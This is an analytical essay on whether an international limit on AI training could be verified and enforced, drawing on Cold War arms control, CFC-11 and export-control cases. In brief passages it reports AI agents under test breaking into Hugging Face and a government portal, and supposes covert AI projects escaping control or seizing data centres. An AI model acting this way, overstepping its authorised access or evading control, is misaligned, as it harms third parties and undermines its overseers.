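Daley's main historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 it suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961. By early 1963 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was again willing to consider two or three, and the United States had lowered its request to seven. The treaty signed that August did not ban underground tests.

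Daley, who gives the Soviet figure as three, points out that each side's number reflected how much uncertainty its government would accept, and that neither came from a scientist. The bargaining was also careless at times. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes informal talks in 1962, held without an interpreter, after which Soviet officials believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

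Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. The American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, spent about five hours with him in July 1962 and thought he was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. In a telegram quoted in the US State Department's *200. Editorial Note*, Thompson added that Khrushchev probably cared more about concealing "his relative weakness". The British Admiralty had opposed inspections thirty years earlier for much the same reason.

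The two sides ended up further apart than three inspections against seven, because Khrushchev withdrew his offer and refused any inspections when the final talks opened in July 1963. SIPRI's book on verification traces the dispute to a deeper disagreement. The Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviet Union saw inspections without disarmament as espionage.

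The United States and the Soviet Union had already tried a halt to nuclear testing without inspectors. They and Britain stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated, and the halt lasted nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). Some American officials worried that Moscow was testing in secret. In August 1961 Moscow announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within days.

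### Who decides that verification is good enough

Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* examines American policy on test bans from President Eisenhower to President Clinton. She found that the dominant assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that made lasting agreements harder to achieve. Daley concludes from her history that instruments narrow the range of reasonable answers, but politicians choose among those that remain.

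One argument over a nuclear test ban concerned explosions in large underground caverns, which muffle the shock. Hiding a test this way was physically possible, but nobody knew how easily a state could dig such a cavern and conceal the work. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that suited the cheater and said that any remaining chance of evasion ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what a state risked if it was caught. *The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article with the same title as Gallagher's book, accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties.

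Coe and Vaynman think writers who stress domestic politics reverse cause and effect. In their view, hawks can block a treaty because the other side, fearing for its security, refuses the inspections that would satisfy them. The test-ban talks give some support to both accounts. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, which suggests that the American standard was open to political choice. But after Khrushchev ruled out all inspections, relaxing that standard would have helped only if the Americans accepted no inspections at all.

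Governments would have to make similar choices about AI, such as how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Daley expects opponents to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Some of their objections will be sound, because better algorithms can make a compute limit obsolete.

### How the problems feed one another

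Daley adds that these problems form a loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival in doubt. Critics in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks need more access, so the fear of spying grows.

He thinks AI makes the loop worse because it improves both monitoring and spying. Software that can find a forbidden training run in a data centre's records might also reveal a laboratory's schedule of experiments. A rival could store the records and analyse them years later with better software, so the inspected government has to guess what future systems will find. In the worked example, this might lower the safe level of detection from 50% to 40%. The deal that needs 44% would then fail, even though monitoring had improved.

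Daley does not measure how strong the loop is, and the missile sensor of the 1980s shows that better technology can also break it. He also describes a favourable case, in which both countries want early warning of each other's large training runs and neither expects a permanent lead. A country that expected one would have little reason to join.

### Three ways to make inspections acceptable

The sensor is a precedent for methods that reveal compliance and little else. Harack and colleagues propose recorders and a neutral data centre that would do this for AI, and their good practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. Daley wants designers to measure what each method leaks, including after many requests, and to let the inspected country see what inspectors collected and kept. He mentions recent work that did this for six limited tasks.

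Such methods assume that the inspected state trusts the equipment and that its rival cannot learn much by combining the results with other intelligence. Daley says nobody has shown that the methods would work against a hostile government. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, but Iraq's experience with infiltrated inspection teams shows why a state might refuse this too.

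Scientists from both sides could also test the methods together before negotiations begin. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing ideas later used in the verification system for a complete nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. He hopes agreed results would make it harder for opponents to invent new technical doubts whenever a deal came close.

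Governments may not accept what their scientists agree on. In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists endorsed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to monitor a nuclear test ban. Kennedy's science adviser told him that the stations would not remove the need for inspections, and Kennedy told Khrushchev that two or three would be far too few.

MIRI thinks verification depends more on political will than on technology. It expects governments to accept fairly invasive checks if they come to agree that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. If the first checks left too much doubt, the other countries would demand more intrusive ones and threaten force against a state that refused, which MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint". Coe and Vaynman's model gives this some support. If fear of AI doubled the value of a deal from 10 to 20, the detection rate needed in the hardest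 case would fall from 89% to 39%. Uppsala University (2026) also concludes from past arms agreements that strong verification is possible under the right political conditions.

MIRI's claim holds only if leaders on both sides are convinced and each believes the other is. Chinese policymakers reportedly have doubts about runaway self-improvement, which makes this harder. Threats may also fail if a ruler fears the inspections more than the punishment. Saddam faced years of sanctions and air strikes and still kept inspectors away from the places that mattered to his safety, though he did not think the weapons themselves would destroy him.

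The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and afterward Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote that new efforts on arms control were needed. In the test-ban talks, Khrushchev was willing by December to accept the two to four inspections he thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered, and by February the Americans were asking for seven. Neither side moved further, and the treaty they signed that summer covered only the tests they could monitor without inspectors.

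## Breaches by firms and citizens

A government can sign a limit on AI, admit inspectors and intend to comply, and still end up in breach because a company on its territory ignores the rules. Private companies build most of the leading AI models, so compliance with an agreement between governments would depend on companies that had not signed it.

### Involuntary defection

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a game that leaders play at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with legislators, ministries, companies and anyone else at home whose support a deal needs. Putnam uses "ratification" for any form of this domestic approval, not only a vote in parliament. For example, ratification fails if trade unions refuse to cooperate with spending cuts that their government has promised to foreign lenders.

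Robert Putnam distinguishes two kinds of broken promise. Voluntary defection is deliberate cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Involuntary defection happens when a state cannot deliver what it promised. In the Kennedy Round trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress refused to approve the change.

Fear of involuntary defection alone can block a deal. In the mid-1980s, German officials doubted that President Reagan could win domestic political support for a smaller budget deficit, even if he sincerely promised one, and their doubt held back economic cooperation among the Western powers.

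A negotiator may also win better terms by saying "I could never get it accepted at home," so the other side has reason to doubt such claims. Putnam warns that a government may pass off a voluntary breach as an involuntary one.

He was writing mainly about deals that fail to win approval, but a company that secretly trains a forbidden model also leaves its government unable to deliver what it promised.

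### Four breaches that look alike

Suppose American intelligence finds a forbidden training run in a Chinese company's data centre, or the reverse. The host government's part in it could have been any of these:

| Breach | What the government knew and did | What would prevent another |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | It directed the work | Making cheating a bad bargain for the government |
| Tolerated | It knew, could have stopped the work and chose not to | Making it costly to look away |
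| Unknown | It had no idea | Better monitoring at home |
| Unstoppable | It knew but lacked the power or legal authority to act | Stronger laws or outside help |

The chips, electricity use and finished model would be the same in every row, and outsiders rarely see the orders, memos and conversations that differ.

A company's breach may be about as dangerous to the compliant state whether or not the company's government knew of it. A government that knew nothing about a company's model can seize it the day after finding out, and so gain the same advantage it would have sought by cheating deliberately. Chayes and Chayes argued that many treaty breaches are not deliberate, but this does little to reassure a state that expects to lose its security either way.

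The host government's behaviour after exposure is only weak evidence of whether it was complicit, because a guilty government would also express shock and punish somebody. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the government was complicit, and that 90% of innocent governments and 60% of complicit ones would shut the project down when confronted. A shutdown would then lower the rival's estimate of complicity only to 40%.

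Accepting excuses weakens deterrence. In the earlier formula, a cheater caught in time got the payoff from open rivalry, P. Suppose instead that with probability e the rival believes the excuse and restores the agreement, which is worth C. If T is the payoff from successful cheating, the detection rate needed to deter cheating becomes

q ≥ (T − C)/(T − eC − (1 − e)P)

With T = 5, C = 3 and P = 1, the required rate is 50% if the rival never believes the excuse, 67% if it believes the excuse half the time, and 100% if it always does.

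Treating every breach as deliberate also makes cheating harder to deter. If there is a one-in-five chance that some company's misconduct will end the agreement, honest compliance is worth 2.6 instead of 3. The cheater's payoffs are unchanged, so a state has less to lose by cheating, and the detection rate needed to deter it rises from 50% to 60%.

### What the law expects of governments

International law usually treats a private company's act as the state's own only if the state directed or controlled it. Many treaties address this by requiring governments to bind private parties through national law. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, must make it a crime for people on their territory to do what the convention forbids states to do.

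States also have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others that they know or should know about. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it inferred from Albania's close watch on the strait that the government must have known about them, and faulted it for giving no warning.

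Due diligence is a standard of effort, so a state can meet it even if the harm still happens. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is stricter because each member must ensure that its national output stays within the limit. A rival worried about a dangerous AI model would want this stricter kind of promise.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

The protocol required countries to end production of CFC-11, a gas used in making insulating foam, by 2010. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that after 2012 the amount of the gas in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%, though changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might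 explain up to half of the estimated rise.

Samples from an observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 came from eastern Asia, because in autumn its levels at the observatory had begun to rise and fall together with those of other industrial gases from that region. Leaks from old buildings and equipment could not plausibly explain the increase, so the researchers suspected unreported new production.

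Air samples could identify a region but not a factory. Undercover investigators identified companies by buying and testing chemicals. *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reports that they found 18 companies in 10 provinces using CFC-11. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports the agency's explanation that firms used CFC-11 because stricter building standards and the phase-out of a substitute had raised the price of legal chemicals, and because the foam industry consisted largely of small firms that were hard to monitor.

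At a treaty meeting in July 2018, Chinese delegates called the campaigners' accusations baseless. Four months later they admitted that China's monitoring system was "extremely weak". Inspectors visited 1,172 companies that autumn. China's own account, *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (UNEP, 2019), describes raids on three illegal plants, one of them behind a seafood workshop. From June 2019, officials also kept a daily watch at the 16 factories that produced the main raw material as a by-product.

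CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. According to *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks, eastern China emitted about 7,200 tonnes a year in 2008–2012, 15,000 in 2014–2017 and 5,000 in 2019. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) concluded that the world had avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because of timely reporting and the Chinese response.

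Even so, this breach is hard to place in the table. Nobody has shown that Beijing ordered the production, and it had little to gain from cheap foam. But its officials knew something of the problem, since China Daily reported that they had already dealt with 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018. A campaigner quoted by Cooling Post said that the three plants could not account for the 40,000–70,000 tonnes a year that the protocol's experts thought illegal producers were making. Other plants may have closed quietly, with or without the knowledge of local officials.

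Outsiders could give China the benefit of the doubt because it had no strategic motive and the ozone layer could survive a few years of extra emissions. A government would have an obvious motive to run a secret AI project, and its rivals might not have years to wait for the facts.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

During the Cold War, Western countries and Japan coordinated their bans on selling military technology to communist states through a committee called CoCom. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, explains that CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement. Each government enforced the rules on its own companies and faced no penalty for doing so badly.

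In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for shaping ship propellers. They cost $17.4 million and could cut along nine axes at once. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. Export rules banned machines with three or more axes, so the companies told licensing officials that the machines had two and were going to a civilian site. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), all four went to a factory in Leningrad, where they could make propellers for quieter submarines. Four smaller milling machines followed, disguised as drilling machines.

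Accounts of the discovery differ. In one, an employee of a trading company involved in the deal tried to blackmail the others and then wrote to CoCom. In another, American defence officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and looked for the cause. The story became public in April 1987, six years after the contracts were signed.

Investigators hired by Toshiba found that Toshiba Machine's top managers had authorised the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Wrubel cites press reports that an official at the trade ministry, which issued the licences, had written a memo advising the company on how to get round the rules, so the Japanese government may not simply have been the company's victim. In Norway the state owned the supplier, and King's College London says this made investigators reluctant to look further.

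Norwegian police later discovered that, over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with controls made by Kongsberg, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. Congress wanted to punish both companies, but American officials preferred to help Japan and Norway improve their controls, which was more effective than mandatory sanctions, according to a paper in the CIA archive. Washington could take this approach because it believed that neither government had armed the Soviet Navy on purpose. It would have been much less forgiving if the sellers had been in a rival country.

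### Chip smugglers and unsupervised agents

American controls on AI chips have the same weakness. Smugglers have sent large numbers of the chips to China, and prosecutors have brought several cases. In the largest, they accuse Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro, and two associates of conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026 and unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

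Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) describes an alleged scheme in which three defendants sold servers to an unnamed company in Southeast Asia and arranged their onward shipment. One of them, Liaw, was a senior vice president and director of Supermicro when prosecutors charged him. Supermicro stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, notes that the company had broken export rules before, in a case involving Iran.

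Within two weeks, prosecutors charged three more people over an alleged plan to smuggle Nvidia AI chips through Thailand. Nvidia said its checks had stopped them from getting any chips from the company, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

If the Super Micro charges are true, a director of a large American company worked against one of his own government's main security policies. Nobody suspects Washington of ordering that. If an American company supplied chips to an unlicensed data centre in the United States, in breach of a treaty, Beijing would have much more reason to suspect Washington.

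A company may also be slow to learn what its own AI systems have done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. In August, OpenAI learned of another intrusion, in June, into an Australian government portal. Neither incident was a forbidden training run, but a government that relied on the company's reports could not have known about them before the company did. An agent able to break into other people's computers might also one day use them for work that nobody had authorised.

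American law would do little to help Washington keep to a limit that the president had agreed with Xi. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a company broke the limit, the government would need some other legal power to stop it.

### Open and authoritarian states

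Critics of a deal with China often assume that Beijing controls its companies, so any Chinese breach must be deliberate. This is partly right. Chinese authorities inspected more than a thousand firms within three months and put officials inside factories, without the long court battles that American companies might start. A government with such powers can hardly claim that it knew about a large AI project but could not stop it.

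A government that can punish firms may still not know what they are doing, however. Beijing's own statement about weak monitoring suggests that it had lost track of much of an industry. Local officials may hide bad news from their superiors, and without a free press the central government has fewer ways of hearing it. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for a frontier AI training run, because a run needs thousands of chips and a few well-known companies would be the most likely to attempt one. It is more believable for a few hundred chips in a warehouse.

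Open states have more trouble hiding complicity in a firm's breach. Journalists exposed the Toshiba sale and printed allegations about Japan's trade ministry, and American prosecutors publish their charges. A Chinese official who ordered a secret project would have less to fear from newspapers or courts, though defectors and foreign spies could still expose it. But companies in open states can lobby against strict laws and challenge them in court, and a new legislature can repeal them. China therefore has more reason to fear that Washington could not hold its own firms to the limits, while the United States has more reason to fear that Beijing would secretly order a breach.

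### What this means for a treaty

A treaty could avoid some arguments about intent by making each government responsible for every large training run on its territory. The government would have to stop a forbidden run within a fixed number of days, whoever started it. Harsher penalties would follow only if the government failed or refused to stop it.

Licensing would make that duty easier to carry out, because any large cluster without a licence would be a breach, whatever its owner used it for. The CFC-11 case suggests controlling the scarce ingredient, since it was easier to watch 16 chemical factories than all the firms making foam. Chips are the comparable ingredient in AI. But Japan also had a licensing system, and Wrubel notes that no Japanese official realised Toshiba Machine had shipped a different model from the one on the permit. Inspectors therefore have to check the equipment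 as well as the paperwork.

Liability gives companies their own reason to obey. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. Even if the whole $17.4 million sale had been profit, a 17% chance of such a penalty would have made it unprofitable on average. China's fines were much weaker. Six firms paid a combined 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 yuan, and the government later promised heavier penalties. Norway proposed raising its time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten, which would help when a breach is discovered years later. Liability can only discourage breaches, because no fine could compensate a rival that had lost its security.

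Employees are often the first to know about a breach. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that the Toshiba inquiry found that whistleblowers had been stifled and records burned. After the CFC-11 scandal, ten Chinese chemical producers set up a hotline with rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, so an informant could earn more than the average fine. An AI treaty would need to go further and let staff report to a joint body without being charged with spying, which neither government would easily accept.

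A joint body could also investigate suspicious sites, so that neither side had to rely on the other's account. Chinese delegates suggested in 2018 that scientists warn the country concerned before publishing. This would help an honest government act quickly but give a dishonest one time to destroy the evidence. Investigators could ask for the chips to be switched off before arguing about blame.

The treaty would also have to specify what happens to the illegal model. If host governments could keep such models, a government could secretly order a company to build one, then stage a raid, blame the company and take the model. Chinese officials incinerated raw materials from an illegal CFC-11 plant, but a government that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have a copy.

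## What a secret AI project could gain before it is found

The objection depends on premise 3, that a cheater can gain something decisive before the others find out. A secret project might gain a temporary lead, a lead it uses to do something irreversible, or a lead that keeps growing because AI speeds up AI research. The objection is weak in the first case and much stronger in the other two.

### What each prize is worth

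A secret project could give a state a better model until its rival finds out, drops the limit and catches up. Even a temporary lead like this is enough for an irreversible use, such as disabling the rival's nuclear forces. If the lead compounds, the rival keeps falling further behind even after it resumes work. Astral Codex Ten gives an economic example of how quickly such gaps open. If the American economy grew 150% a year and China's grew 100%, the United States would be about nine times bigger after ten years.

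Suppose an agreement runs for ten years. Each state gets a payoff of 3 a year if both comply (30 in all) and 1 a year if there is no limit (10 in all). If one state cheats, it gets 5 in the first year and the other gets nothing. Payoffs in later years depend on what the cheater gains from its secret project.

| Prize | What happens after the first year | Cheater's total | Compliant party's total | Highest chance of cheating at which signing pays |
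|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead | Both get 1 a year | 14 | 9 | 95% |
| Irreversible use | Cheater gets 5 a year, its victim −10 | 50 | −90 | 17% |
| Self-feeding lead | Cheater gains 1 more each year, its victim 1 less | 95 | −45 | 27% |

A cheater that wins only a temporary lead gets 14, when it could have had 30 by complying. Cheating would be the better choice only if its year in the lead were worth more than 21. The compliant party gets 9, only slightly less than the 10 it would have had without a limit, so it risks little by signing even if it strongly suspects its rival will cheat. The payoffs are invented, but the other two rows show why the argument made by critics of AI limits depends on cheating bringing a lasting advantage.

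### Doing lasting harm with a short lead

The AI Futures Project's list of unsolved problems includes a version of the fear that a cheater could gain an irreversible advantage. According to *Plan A*, if the United States and China agreed not to build AI superweapons, one of them might gain a military advantage by developing them in secret. Without such an agreement, an arms race in these weapons might destroy the planet.

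How much a secret AI project could gain before it is found depends largely on whether its weapons need factories. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter argued that a secret AI would normally have to build robots, then better robots, and then chips and drone armies. Other governments would probably notice the construction and bomb it. The commenter made an exception for a superintelligence that could make an army of nanobots in a basement.

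A cyberattack is a more ordinary exception, since it needs no factory. AI agents can already break into a company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but disabling a nuclear power's forces would be far harder. The attacker could not rehearse against the real systems without risking exposure, and a partial success would leave the victim able to retaliate. Moscow's secret biological weapons brought it little usable advantage for a similar reason. The prospect of an irreversible advantage is therefore a strong argument against a limit only if a modest lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, which nobody has shown.

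### When a lead feeds on itself

A self-feeding lead would depend on the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this loop would keep accelerating by itself, without any growth in staff, chips or data. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are university economists. In their model, the loop's strength is the product of three quantities:

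strength = r × u × c

Here r is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The other two variables, u and c, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The variable u is the increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher, and c is the number of points gained when methods become about 2.7 times more efficient. If the strength is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, while below 1 progress slows unless developers keep adding people or compute.

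The researchers put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c at about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if u is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. To reach that threshold, a model one point better than the last would have to make the whole research effort about 15% more productive.

They estimate that u has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

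ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09 per point

which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true strength may be lower.

A loop of 0.56 still helps a growing company. If the three quantities stayed constant, methods would eventually improve about 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or 2.3, times as fast as they would from new staff and chips alone. A covert project benefits less, because it can hardly add staff and chips without attracting attention.

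The estimate is also an average, and the researchers think u is rising. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine of the 16 points, u would recently have been at the 15% threshold. Two of the researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They thought shortages of data or compute might stop it, but did not find the evidence for any such bottleneck overwhelming.

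Forecasts also differ widely. In August 2025 METR asked for the chance that effective compute, which combines compute with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about the leading companies, not a hidden project, but even a small chance that a cheater would gain a lead its rivals could never close may deter a cautious government from accepting limits.

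### What the newest measurements show

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work while people supervise. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

This share is a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly while people did everything else at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or lower, if people spend a long time checking Claude's work.

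In September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's review, published in November, came closer to finding one. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

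Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of tests had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and did not think growth in computing power explained it.

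The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. But METR thought progress could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research. For now, Anthropic's researchers mostly use Claude as an assistant. Some employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The overall pace of progress suggests a much smaller gain, which is a reason to distrust figures from staff surveys.

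Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the cuts partly because publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and those others would include a covert project.

If the pace of AI progress has doubled, a project with Anthropic's resources that worked in secret for a year while everyone else stopped would gain about as much as two years of progress at the old pace. That would be a large lead, but not yet a runaway one. A project with fewer resources would gain less.

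### What a covert project lacks

Its main handicap is a shortage of compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess in *Plan A* is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, about six times slower. Its 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times. In the group's scenario, a covert project with 1.5 million chips has about 1/67 as much research compute as the declared projects. If the rule holds over so large a gap, the project would be

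6^(log₁₀ 67) ≈ 26 times slower

Research that took the declared projects six months would take the covert one about 13 years. Estimates range from 5 to 22 years, so the conclusion depends heavily on the rule.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 hidden H100s could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about 45 days. If the project also needed nine times as much computation for experiments, it would take about 15 months. A cheater that copied published methods could skip many of the experiments.

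Better methods may not make up for the shortage, because many of them work best at large scale. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Tripling A alone leaves it at 100, while tripling both raises it to 900. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of gains from better methods. But developers may have found methods that suit large scale only because their compute was growing, and a project with few chips would look for others.

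A covert project would also have fewer researchers, and AI may not solve this problem. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that automation will soon increase the effective workforce of each leading American company from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. The extra workers would be copies of a model, and each copy needs chips to run. A covert project that replaced people with AI would have fewer people who might reveal it, but even less compute for experiments.

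A secret project would also have no customers. Companies sell access to their models, spend the income on more chips and learn from how people use their products. A government could replace the income with public money, much as AI companies already rely heavily on investors. But the project could not buy many chips without leaving a trail, and it would have to find another source of user data. Secrecy would add work, such as dispersing sites and hiding purchases.

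Theft could remove several of these handicaps at once. If the cheater stole the weights of a rival's best model, it would start from the frontier without training anything. In the AI Futures scenario, the two governments do not let companies resume building more powerful models until they are confident they can prevent such theft. *Plan A* lists as an open question whether they could know early on that they can prevent it. The project would still need chips to run and improve the stolen model.

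### Whether fear of AI would stop a cheater

The cheater also risks losing control of what it builds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, warns that full recursive self-improvement might make this more likely. A covert project could not easily invite outside evaluators to look for problems, and fear of discovery might lead its staff to cut corners. An AI agent that escaped and attacked another computer could expose the project.

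Members of the public and the AI Futures Project debated whether this risk would deter governments. One commenter argued that if the United States and China were worried enough to sign a strict agreement, they would probably be too frightened of AI to cheat. The commenter also put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project above 70%, and thought the cheater would know it might be bombed.

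Another replied that each state could still gain power by building an AI system slightly stronger than the agreement allowed. If the two governments thought AI was more dangerous, they would set a lower cap and then be tempted to exceed it.

Suppose each step up in AI capability is worth 3 to a state, and being one step ahead of its rival is worth another 4. Each step also adds risk, which a state counts as a loss of 1 for the first step, 2 for the second and 4 for the third. Two rival states would agree to stop after two steps, because if both took the third, each would gain 3 and lose 4. But a state that cheated and took the third step alone would gain 7 and lose 4.

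If the danger doubles, the harm from successive steps becomes 2, 4, 8 and 16. The states would then agree to stop after one step, and a cheater who took the second would again gain 7 and bear 4 in harm. Greater fear here lowers the agreed cap but does not reduce the temptation to cheat.

The result changes if the danger rises suddenly. If the step just beyond the cap brings a loss of 50, no sensible government would take it for a gain of 7. Fear therefore deters cheating well if leaders believe the cap lies just short of a disaster, but poorly if they have left a wide safety margin or think the danger grows gradually. Someone replied to the commenter who expected cheating to be worthwhile that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when breaking them would benefit them. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that this relies on honour, not fear of AI.

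A government would also need to fear superintelligent AI more to refrain from cheating on an agreement than to sign one. In the same discussion, a participant imagined that both governments had learned of a method so efficient that either could run superintelligent AI without the other knowing. Each would then have to hold back even if it thought its rival might not.

Leaders who doubt the danger, as Chinese policymakers reportedly do, may also expect to gain less from cheating. If their doubts are sincere, they have little reason to secretly pursue runaway self-improvement, though they might still want a temporary lead or a better cyberweapon.

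### How the height of the limit matters

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin observed that a violation of a given size matters more when the permitted forces are small. Likewise, a given number of hidden chips matters more when few chips are permitted.

Suppose a state has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents, well within the range of estimates given earlier. The table compares them with different amounts of compute that an agreement might let a single declared project use for AI research. The speeds are based on the rule that a tenth of the compute makes progress six times slower, which is a rough guide at best for gaps as wide as the one in the first row.

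| Legal research compute (H100-equivalents) | Hidden share of the total | Speed of the covert project compared with the legal one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.1% | 216 times slower |
| 1 million | 9% | 6 times slower |
| 100,000 | 50% | Equal |
| 10,000 | 91% | 6 times faster |
| None | 100% | No legal project to compare |

The hidden chips perform the same amount of computation in every row, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for eight of the largest training runs of 2025.

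In an AI Futures Project discussion, a member of the group said that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give little strategic advantage under the group's plan, which keeps adding legal compute, but might give one if governments dismantled the chip industry. By 2040, a covert project that had made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030 might be only a few years from automating AI research, and it would probably reach superintelligence within a few years of that. The member thought it was not obvious which way such a contest would go.

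The commenter who had proposed dismantling the industry thought the lower limit might be safer. The commenter believed that most chips break after about five years of use, so a stock hidden in 2030 would be largely gone by 2040 unless the cheater could replace it. A state that had closed its chip factories would find that hard.

The other reason is that a clever secret AI would have less to work with in a world with little computing power and few robots. Under the AI Futures plan, the cheater could use such an AI to plan how to seize a few percent of the huge legal data centres, then connect it to an existing large robot economy and drone army. A low limit makes hidden chips matter more relative to other AI projects, but it may also make the AI they produce harder to turn into power.

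Lowering the limit would also make the inspectors' job much harder. To hold a covert project to 0.1% of legal research compute, they could miss at most 100,000 chips if the agreement allowed 100 million, but only 1,000 if it allowed 1 million. The low end of the MIRI researcher's guess at how many chips would escape is 10,000.

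## Whether the other side could answer in time

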